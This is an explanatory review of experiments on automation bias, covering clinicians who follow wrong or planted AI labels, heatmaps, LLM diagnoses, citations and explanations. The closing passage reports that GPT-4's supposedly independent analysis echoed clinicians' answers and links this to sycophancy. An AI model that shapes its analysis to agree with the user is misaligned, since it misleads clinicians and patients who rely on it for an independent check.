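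A later experiment found a much larger benefit from explanations. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes the study, by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane and colleagues. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first without AI, then with an AI's suggested category, and finally with both the category and a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which areas of the image influenced the AI's output. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's categories by one step without telling the radiologists.

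The radiologists followed a shifted category in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding. When they saw it only after recording their own reading, they wrongly changed a correct answer in 33.9%, so recording an answer first seems to have given them little protection. With heatmaps, both rates fell to about 17% or 18%.

The heatmaps may explain only part of the improvement. The radiologists always saw them in the third round, after they had already seen the same mammograms twice. The researchers had also altered the suggested category but apparently not the model behind it, so a heatmap could highlight a harmless-looking area while the label indicated cancer, and this mismatch could have exposed the planted error. A biased model may produce a heatmap that matches its wrong prediction, which makes the error harder for a clinician to notice.

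### Following the AI and moving toward it

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real software errors. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this problem by using a working AI model and leaving its mistakes unchanged. Their 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers had trained the model on one collection of breast cancer images but also used it on images from two others. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

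The percentage of tumour cells in a sample matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if there are too few. The researchers used 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing, as the threshold, and counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of the threshold as the true value. They measured automation bias by negative consultations, which here meant changing a correct estimate to an incorrect one to follow an incorrect AI estimate.

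To measure anchoring, they instead asked how far the AI's number pulled the final estimate, whether or not it crossed the line. They fitted a statistical model of the form

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

so raising the AI's estimate by 10 percentage points raised the expert's final estimate by about 4.4 points on average. The experts gave the AI almost as much weight as their own earlier judgment.

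The two measures distinguish outcomes better than they distinguish mental processes. An expert may treat the AI's advice the same way in two cases, yet only one of them may count as automation bias. Suppose the true value and her first estimate are both 20%, and the AI's estimate is 40%. If she moves a little under halfway toward the AI's estimate, she ends up at about 29%, which crosses the threshold and counts as automation bias. If the true value and her first estimate are both 5% and the AI's estimate is 30%, moving the same fraction of the way takes her to about 16%, which does not count.

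In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, experts moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected an earlier mistake in 29 of these and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, which gives the 7% rate of negative consultations. These changes therefore did slightly more harm than good, even though the AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average. However, as in the older before-and-after studies, no control group repeated the assessments without AI, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with it.

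The experts seemed able to tell good advice from bad. When the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, its weight in the statistical model was 0.74, compared with 0.30 when it was further away. Part of that gap would appear even if they ignored the AI, because someone who makes an unusually bad first estimate will probably do better the second time. Still, a weight of 0.30 suggests that poor advice also influenced their estimates.

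For half of the images, the experts had only 10 seconds. Time pressure raised the average weight of the AI's advice from 0.48 to 0.54. It also made automation bias errors larger but no more frequent, though this finding is based on only 19 negative consultations with time pressure and 19 without. In those cases, final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 points without it. The researchers did not test that difference for significance because there were so few cases. A 10-second countdown also differs from the pressure that builds up over a shift with a long list of patients.

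### Cancers the AI did not mark

The experiments so far mostly concern a wrong number or label, which clinicians can question, but when an AI misses a cancer, it leaves no mark for them to question. In a study published in July 2026, Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 10 mammography readers, who read the same 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The cases included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 healthy patients in whom it had marked something, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

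For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They seem to have made omission errors, taking the lack of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer. They also moved their gaze to new points slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

False marks had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy patients with AI, compared with 21% without it. The AI gave each mark a score, and a low score may have reassured readers about areas they would otherwise have called suspicious. In one healthy patient, six of the ten readers wrongly marked something when reading alone. The AI marked three areas in that patient but scored them at only 10% to 35%, and with its help only two readers wrongly marked something.

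The eye-movement data are less clear than the accuracy figures. AuntMinnie links shorter fixations (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56) to the missed cancers, but *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract about the study, links them to the false marks. Either way, a difference of 0.02 seconds is weak evidence of how carefully someone was looking.

### Learning from what happens to patients

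Clinicians might also find out that a program is wrong by seeing what happens to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with 105 physicians in one experiment and 118 in another, all recruited through an online survey platform. Each physician imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI had labelled 30 fictitious patients "highly sensitive" to the drug and 30 "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

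The labels were meaningless, because patients in both groups had the same chance of recovery. The drug worked in the first experiment but not in the second. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Drug that worked | Drug that did nothing |
|---|---|---|
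| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

Physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the favourable label and rated it more effective for them. In the second experiment, they also thought a useless drug worked.

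The label affected the results physicians saw as well as their beliefs. With the drug that worked, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" ones. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and about 14 in the second would recover. The AI appeared to be right only because physicians had followed it. To find the mistake, a physician had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other, and 70% of them recovered in both groups.

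With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the two recovery rates could easily differ by 10 or 15 percentage points by chance, so an individual physician might have seen data that supported the labels. But chance would have favoured the "lowly sensitive" group just as often, so its effect should largely have cancelled out over 105 physicians. Their average ratings for the two groups still differed by 18.5 points.

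To judge the useless drug, physicians also needed to know how untreated patients fared. On average, they left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which gave them little evidence. But they left about 19 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated, of whom about 13 would have recovered anyway. Many physicians seem to have rated how often treated patients recovered rather than how much the drug contributed. Ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which matches the recovery rate among treated patients.

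After the first experiment, the physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, even though they had just seen 60 outcomes that did not support its labels. Neither this rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how strongly the labels affected their treatment decisions.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable. The disease was invented, so physicians could not draw on their own knowledge. In ordinary practice, they learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. They also were not told whether anyone had validated the AI. These reasons justify following the labels for the first few patients better than for the last, and they do not explain why physicians rated the drug so differently for the two groups at the end.

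It is also unclear whether the effect has much to do with AI. No group received the same labels from a human expert, and the researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites another experiment in which wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

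Hospital physicians usually get slower and less complete feedback than these volunteers did. If a program rates a patient's risk of a blood clot as low, her physician may not order a scan, and a clot may never appear in her record. The program can then seem accurate because its low scores kept physicians from finding the clots it missed.

### Whether experience protects

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions best in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but they may just have been better at reading mammograms. The radiologists did not also read mammograms without AI, so the experiment cannot show how much of their advantage came from resisting the AI.

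In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Without AI, the inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced groups rated 60% to 63% of these scans as unremarkable. With the false marks, that share dropped to 23% in the inexperienced group and 47% in the moderately experienced group, but stayed at 63% in the very experienced group. The groups therefore differed in how they responded to the AI. However, each group contributed only 30 ratings, so one or two unusual readers could have had a large effect.

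The difference was smaller in Pesapane's study. When radiologists saw the shifted category first, the least experienced followed it in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. Each group had only two radiologists.

Pathology experts with more experience gave less weight to the AI. In the statistical model, the weight differed by about 0.18 between experts with under 5 years of experience and those with over 15, but only two of the 28 experts had under 5 years. The weights cover both correct and incorrect advice, so experienced experts may also have ignored corrections they needed.

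The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' two experiments had worked for an average of 13 and almost 11 years, respectively, yet they showed the same pattern as members of the public. Because the disease and drug were invented, the physicians could not know from experience what to expect. Experience seems to help most when clinicians can judge the case directly, as when a neuroradiologist looks at the artery under a false mark. It may help less with a risk score that they cannot recalculate, or with a cancer that the AI has not marked.

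## Experiments with wrong or misleading text from language models

A language model can support a wrong diagnosis with several paragraphs of reasons or a list of sources, whereas a wrong label such as "malignant" comes with no argument. The model's tone is usually as confident as when it is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that such fluent text makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. Several experiments published in 2026 come closer to testing it.

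### Planted errors in ChatGPT's diagnoses

The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025; published in *NEJM AI* in 2026) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual reference sources.

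The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to see ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, they planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
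|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The unadjusted gap, from 84.9% to 73.3%, is 11.6 points, and the adjusted gap is 14.0. The two are easy to confuse. The Italian news agency LaPresse, for example, printed a claim that the fall from 84.9% to 73.3% is 14 points. The 14.0 is a statistical model's estimate of how far apart the groups would have been if they had matched on the characteristics in the model. Since the adjustment widens the gap by 2.4 points, the physicians who saw errors presumably had a slight advantage on those characteristics. They might have included a few more strong diagnosticians, for instance, whose good answers hid some of the harm. With 22 people in each group, an imbalance of that size can easily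 arise by chance.

Even the adjusted gap understates how much an error affected performance on the vignette that contained it, because the gap is averaged over all six vignettes and only three had planted errors. If the errors did not affect performance on the other three, the gap on the vignettes with errors would be 28 points for the reasoning score and about 37 for the leading diagnosis.

Many physicians also never saw the errors, because only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If planted errors had no effect on the physicians who didn't consult it, the loss among those who did was about 40 points (28 / 0.7) on each vignette with an error. This is a rough upper estimate, because some of the loss may have occurred on vignettes without errors. For example, a physician who noticed an error in ChatGPT's advice on the second vignette may have ignored good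 advice on the fourth.

The trial had no group without access to AI, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of correct advice, as it did for the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The second group presumably scored around 60% on the vignettes with errors. If physicians would also have scored 60% on these vignettes without AI, the planted errors did no harm and only failed to help. If they would have scored 75%, the errors lowered their score by 15 points. Without that comparison, the trial also can't show whether a chatbot that is wrong half the time is worse than no chatbot.

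The trial also had no untrained physicians, so it shows that trained physicians still followed some bad advice but not whether the 20-hour course helped. Francesco Branda, who wrote a letter about the trial to *NEJM AI* with the epidemiologist Massimo Ciccozzi, told LaPresse that training sometimes makes physicians more vulnerable by making them feel competent. Testing that claim would also require a comparison with untrained physicians. Qazi's group has since tested a different remedy, a behavioural nudge, in a trial with 72 physicians (Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

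In the same article, Ciccozzi made the more surprising claim that physicians with over 10 years' experience were more vulnerable than their younger colleagues. The trial's abstract reports no comparison by experience, and a trial of this size could hardly support one. The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 2.9 points for the overall effect. If half the physicians had more than 10 years' experience, the standard error for the difference between the two halves would be twice that. The difference would reach statistical significance only if the errors lowered experienced physicians' performance by at least 11 points more than the others'.

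The claim also conflicts with most of the experiments with wrong scores and labels, in which experience protected clinicians somewhat or made no difference. It could still be true of chatbots, perhaps because older physicians have used them less, but there is very little evidence for it so far.

The registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, gives an enrolment of 50, but the results cover only 44 participants. If the other six left after the researchers had assigned them to groups, and more of them left one group than the other, their absence could have shifted the result in either direction.

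### Whether a colleague's mistake would do the same

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a colleague would have the same effect. If they are right, Qazi and colleagues measured how physicians respond to wrong opinions in general, and the effect has little to do with AI.

Some evidence supports this. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease?* describes earlier research in which physicians accepted correct suggested diagnoses more readily than they rejected incorrect ones. Seeing correct or incorrect suggestions first did not change how they treated later ones. In the experiment cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong advice did about as much harm when it was attributed to a human expert. The triage notes that mentioned heart failure, which nurses or other staff had written, may have steered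 emergency physicians in a similar way.

Qazi and colleagues' data cannot show whether physicians are misled more by ChatGPT than by a colleague, because both of their groups knew that the advice came from ChatGPT. A trial could test this by giving every physician the same vignettes and the same wrong diagnoses in the same words, but telling half of them that a colleague wrote the advice and the other half that ChatGPT did. A third group, given no advice, would show how far accuracy falls from the unaided level. The trial should also include some correct advice, since physicians might follow ChatGPT more often in general without being any worse at spotting its mistakes. If accuracy fell equally under both labels, that would support the objection that wrong advice misleads physicians just as much when they think it comes from a colleague.

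However, changing the label would test only the effect of beliefs about the source. A real colleague might write "PE? not sure", while ChatGPT writes four paragraphs that weigh the symptoms and recommend a scan. To test whether the writing itself persuades physicians, the researchers would have to vary the text and the label independently, so that some physicians read a colleague's real note labeled as ChatGPT's and others read ChatGPT's text labeled as a colleague's.

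Even if the objection is correct, the errors made the physicians' answers worse. The objection matters more for the remedy, because a warning about AI would be too narrow if physicians defer to any confident second opinion. The source of the opinion could still affect how often harm occurs. Suppose a physician sees 1,000 patients, asks a colleague about 50 of them and a chatbot about all of them, and both are wrong 10% of the time. She then gets 5 wrong opinions from the colleague and 100 from the chatbot. The chatbot may also give the same wrong answer to thousands of other physicians, whereas colleagues tend to make different mistakes.

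### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A common remedy for made-up answers is to have the model cite its sources so the clinician can check them. Chanda and colleagues built such a system, called CORA, for their dermatology study. CORA searches 72 European guidelines and a dermatology textbook for passages relevant to a question. If an automated check finds the passages insufficient, CORA rewrites the query and searches again, up to three rounds in total. A language model, Llama-4 Scout, then answers from the ten highest-ranked passages and lists the ones it used.

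Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. The researchers planted no errors, so all of CORA's wrong answers were the system's own mistakes.

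After seeing CORA's answers, physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a study of 185 second-year medical students who used a chatbot, the corresponding numbers were 65 improvements and 26 deteriorations.

The published counts imply that six of the 23 reversals happened when CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer, so these were slips or second thoughts. That leaves 17 negative consultations (2.3% of all decisions), in which the physician switched to a wrong answer by following CORA.

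The more striking results appear when the decisions are split by what physicians thought of the citations.

| | Physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

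When CORA gave a wrong answer, physicians who saw no support for it almost always kept their own. Those who thought they saw support gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%). That is not far below the 77% who switched when CORA was right, so physicians who had accepted a citation were not much better than chance at telling good advice from bad.

A passage can be accurate and still not support the answer. In an invented example, a physician answers a question about treating acne in a pregnant woman by choosing a drug that is safe in pregnancy. The system recommends doxycycline, which doctors generally avoid in pregnancy, and cites a textbook passage saying that doxycycline works well for acne. The passage covers the right disease and drug but not pregnancy. A physician who checks only whether the source is real and relevant will find nothing wrong with it. Chanda and colleagues suggest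 that a citation like this may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verified.

Still, it was usually sensible to give weight to the citations. When only CORA or only the physician was right, it was CORA in 121 of 144 cases (84%) where the physician saw support and in 50 of 75 (67%) where the physician saw none. A physician who always copied CORA's answer would have been right in 87.5% of decisions, compared with the 82.6% that physicians reached with their own judgment. Many of the harmful changes were therefore reasonable decisions that turned out wrong, and urging physicians to be more sceptical could lower their accuracy.

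The 34.8% and 92.0% figures are based on only 23 and 25 decisions, respectively. Their 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%. The intervals don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but its true size could be far from 57 points.

A bigger problem is that Chanda and colleagues did not control which citations seemed supportive, because physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already doubted her own choice may have read the passages generously, while a confident one may have quickly noticed what they left out. Doubt would then explain both the favourable rating and the change of mind, and the citation might have had little effect. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would separate the effects of doubt and citations by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that actually support the answer, passages that only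 match the topic, passages that contradict the answer, or no passages.

In some ways the study made checking easier than it would be in a clinic. The software highlighted relevant sentences, and physicians had to judge each passage before they could move on. They also did not see which guideline or textbook a passage came from, and a respected name might have made it more persuasive. But they were not allowed to look anything up elsewhere. The conditions also favoured CORA, because the researchers chose only from questions for which it had found enough material, fewer than half of the 4,855 they had collected.

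### Step-by-step reasons and lists of diagnoses

An explanation could protect clinicians better than a citation if it lets them see where the reasoning goes wrong. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed a free-text answer. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, and did not correct the model's mistakes.

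The *standard* format gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The *differential* format listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each. In the *chain-of-thought* format, the model reasoned step by step toward one diagnosis.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over those without AI | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
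|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 75% | 5.0 points | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| differential | 65% | 2.5 points | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| chain-of-thought | 80% | 12.2 points | 91% to 94% | 30% |

(For the differential format, the table counts only the first diagnosis on the list. The ranges arise because the researchers reported cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately.)

Only the gain with chain-of-thought reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues attribute it to radiologists' ability to check the reasoning and override it where it failed, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. With chain-of-thought reasoning, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often as with almost no explanation, and followed right ones slightly more often.

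The advice also differed in accuracy between the formats. The same model got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 13 when it listed five diagnoses. Judging by how often radiologists followed the list, three more correct diagnoses at the top of the list would have raised their accuracy by roughly 6 points or more, over half of the 9.7-point gap between those two groups.

Chain-of-thought reasoning kept its advantage when the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but lost it when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, radiologists got 94.0% right with chain-of-thought reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the standard format and 77.6% without AI. Accuracy that high with AI suggests that GPT-4 was right in most of these cases, so there were few mistakes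 for an explanation to expose.

When the researchers adjusted for decision time and the length of the text and answers, the gain over no AI shrank from 12.2 points to 4.6. That adjustment may remove part of the real benefit, since a good explanation could work by making people spend longer on a case.

The result for the list is harder to dismiss, although these numbers are also small. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases with the list, five with the standard format and four with step-by-step reasons, so the groups did not see the same set of mistakes. But the difference between following up to 31% of wrong diagnoses and following at least 63% is large.

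One case suggests how a list of possible diagnoses can mislead. A 59-year-old woman had pain and inflammation in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in the liver. The correct diagnosis was a melanoma that had started in the eye. The chain-of-thought advice gave that diagnosis, based partly on the long-standing blindness. The list put "metastatic carcinoma" first, followed by lymphoma, an inflammatory disease, sarcoma and sarcoidosis, and did not include melanoma.

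A radiologist who compares those five will probably choose the first, because it explains the liver masses best. Spitzer and colleagues cite older research in which people who used branching diagrams of possible faults overlooked causes that the diagrams left out. A list of five may also look complete, and a reader who has just ruled out four options may feel that she has been careful enough. Doctors learn to write such lists because thinking of alternatives keeps them from settling on one diagnosis too soon, but reading a list doesn't make them think of alternatives.

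### The same kind of explanation for doctors and lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, included 623 people without medical training. Unlike the radiologists, they could not compare an AI's reasons with images they knew how to read. Each person saw 12 photographs of skin and judged whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An image-recognition model classified 10 of the 12 correctly.

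Everyone saw the image model's prediction. Some people also saw a heatmap, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. The language model GPT-4V wrote the explanations, which had to justify whatever the image model had predicted.

| Shown with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| only the model's confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
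| heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. People seem to have accepted more of the AI's answers as the supporting material became more convincing, without getting better at telling which answers were correct. When the AI was wrong, written explanations did more harm than the prediction alone, but the difference was only just statistically significant (P = 0.035).

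Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanations still raised accuracy on average. They raised it by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong, so they improve average accuracy whenever the AI is right in more than about 58% of cases. In the study it was right in 83%. The explanations therefore raised accuracy by making people follow the AI more, as Schoeffer and colleagues warn can happen.

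In one case, the AI mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation listed the usual warning signs, including that one half of the mole did not match the other. Such features were often only partly present or hard to see, but a lay person could not know how much asymmetry is normal. Even when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor, lay people found them more persuasive than poor heatmaps or poor sets of similar photographs. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lay people also found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

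Xu and colleagues also recruited 153 primary care physicians, but gave them the much harder task of naming the disease in each photograph, with up to three guesses, from a range of 34 conditions. Their first guess was right 11.5% of the time without AI and 21.5 percentage points more often with it. The gain was smallest with written explanations. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives it as 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the bare prediction, a difference that was not significant.

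When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted bad advice because they could compare it with what they knew. This may be true, but the physicians started at only 11.5% accuracy, so it could fall by at most 11.5 percentage points, whereas the lay people started at about 70%. A physician who replaced her own wrong guess with the AI's wrong guess would have followed bad advice without lowering her score.

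The 153 physicians saw about 380 wrong predictions in total. At their usual accuracy, they would have answered correctly on their own in only about 44 of these cases, or 11 for each format. An RSR calculated from so few cases would be very imprecise.

The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students. They called a participant "deferential" if she got answers right only when the AI was right, and found more deferential participants among the students than among the physicians. But this definition doesn't separate deference from lack of knowledge. The task was so hard that a physician who ignored the AI completely would still have about a three in four chance of missing all of the two or three cases it got wrong, and the researchers would then count her as deferential. Lack of knowledge would also explain why deferential physicians had done worse before they saw the AI's answers.

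The measure works better for comparing randomly assigned groups, which should be about equally knowledgeable. Some physicians saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis, as they often would at work, and others saw it only afterwards. With written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher among those who saw the AI's answer first, the largest increase of any format. Physicians may therefore be less resistant to a fluent explanation when they don't yet have a diagnosis to compare it with. However, each of the eight combinations of format and order had only about 19 physicians, so the increase amounts to three or four people.

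Written explanations made physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI, and the benefit remained when the AI was wrong. Lay people's confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy when a written explanation accompanied a wrong prediction. Knowing that she is unsure helps a physician even if her first guess is no better, because she can refer the patient to a dermatologist or take a biopsy.

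## Trials in which the AI's advice was left unaltered

When researchers plant errors in an AI's advice, they decide how often it is wrong. To find out whether clinicians do better with the AI than without it, they have to leave its advice unaltered, so that it makes mistakes at its natural rate. These trials measure a net effect, which is the number of errors the AI helps clinicians correct minus the number it leads them to make. However, wrong advice is usually rare in such trials, and the AI's error rate on the chosen cases may differ from its error rate on a ward.

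### Early trials of chatbots

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work with or without GPT-4 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Both groups could use their normal references and had an hour for up to six vignettes based on real patients. For each vignette, they listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely and proposed next steps.

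The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% CI −4 to 8), so the trial did not show a benefit but did not rule out a moderate one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used the chatbot. But they chose their own questions, while the researchers gave GPT-4 the vignettes with a prompt they had refined over several rounds. Some physicians may have rejected good answers, and others may never have got them because they asked poor questions.

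The scoring also favours a program that writes a lot. Of the 19 points available per vignette, 12 are for listing findings for and against the three diagnoses, and only 4 are for the final diagnosis and next steps. GPT-4 can quickly fill in every box, whereas a physician with ten minutes per case may leave some half empty. GPT-4's lead on this score therefore doesn't mean it was that much better at finding the diagnosis.

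A later trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, found a far larger benefit. It ran from December 2024 to May 2025 with 60 physicians, 58 of whom finished. All had completed AI training that covered language models. Those with access to a language model scored an average of 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources only. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2), and the two groups took about the same time per case. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

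Both groups had been trained in AI, so the trial measured the effect of access to AI among trained physicians and not the effect of the training, although its abstract presents the result as a reason to train physicians in AI. The physicians without AI also scored far lower than those in the American trial, which left much more room for AI to improve scores.

### A synthesis of two opinions

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused Goh and colleagues' vignettes and scoring scheme but changed how physicians worked with the AI. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case and then write a synthesis of its own analysis and the clinician's. The synthesis showed who had proposed each diagnosis, where GPT-4 and the clinician agreed or disagreed, and the points for and against each option.

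The trial compared two workflows among 70 clinicians, almost all specialists in internal medicine. In the *AI-first* group, 27 clinicians pasted in the vignette and saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. They could then ask for the synthesis. In the *AI-second* group, 43 clinicians first answered with conventional resources, then pasted in the vignette and their answers. They saw the AI's analysis and the synthesis, and had to keep or revise their answers.

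Clinicians scored 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, compared with 75% using conventional resources only. The gains were 9.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6).

No separate group worked without AI, so the 75% baseline comes from the AI-second group's own answers before they saw the AI's output. This makes the trial a before-and-after study for that group, and a second look alone might have improved some answers. These clinicians also knew they would get another chance, so they may have put less effort into the first attempt. The AI-first result compares different clinicians, which avoids the second-look problem, but it depends on the same baseline. Physicians without GPT-4 in the earlier trial had only one attempt and scored almost the same on the same vignettes, which is reassuring.

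Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to their collaborative design. That is plausible, but no group used ordinary ChatGPT for comparison, and the two trials differed in other ways. In the earlier trial, 28% of the physicians had used a language model at most once. In the Everett trial a year later, only 6 of the 70 clinicians had never used one. The researchers also showed participants how to paste the whole vignette into the system, so the AI always had the full case. Ordinary ChatGPT might have done nearly as well with the same demonstration.

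The AI's analysis still needed checking. For one vignette, it described the patient as having a fever, although the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the 100.4°F threshold for a fever. A clinician in the AI-first group pointed out the mistake, and the AI corrected it.

### Whether the AI should go first

The AI-first group's overall score was 3.0 points higher than the AI-second group's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

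The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most directly affect a patient's care. This is equivalent to a little over a third of a point on the four-point scale used for these parts. The evidence is weaker than the interval suggests, because this was one of several secondary comparisons and the simple test used treated cases as independent, although cases from the same clinician tend to be similar.

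Because the AI-second group recorded answers before and after using the AI, Everett and colleagues could count changes in both directions. The score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). The rises were also larger on average, totaling 102 points compared with 13 for the falls.

Some of the 12 drops in score may not reflect harm from the AI. Eleven were of a single point, and two graders could differ by up to two points on a case's total without having to reconcile their scores. Many of the small gains could also be due to differences in grading. The AI probably misled some clinicians in the AI-first group too, but nobody can count those cases because that group never recorded independent answers.

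Showing the AI's advice first might help because clinicians may find it more persuasive before they have committed to an answer, which is useful as long as the AI is usually right. Clinicians who answer first may also be reluctant to change their answers.

Another possibility is that the AI gave less useful advice when it went second. Everett and colleagues noticed in the transcripts that its supposedly independent analysis often resembled the clinician's answer. They sampled 29 cases from each group, covering two vignettes, and compared the AI's lists with the first answers of clinicians in the AI-second group. The AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it was given those answers, and in 3% when it was given only the vignette. For next steps, the shares were 52% and 24%.

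This is anchoring in reverse, with the clinician's opinion influencing the AI's. GPT-4 was instructed to complete its own analysis before considering the clinician's answers, but the clinician had pasted those answers in along with the vignette. A language model generates its reply from all the text it has received, including any text it has been told to disregard. Everett and colleagues also point to research on *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. Sycophancy can arise because developers train the models on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

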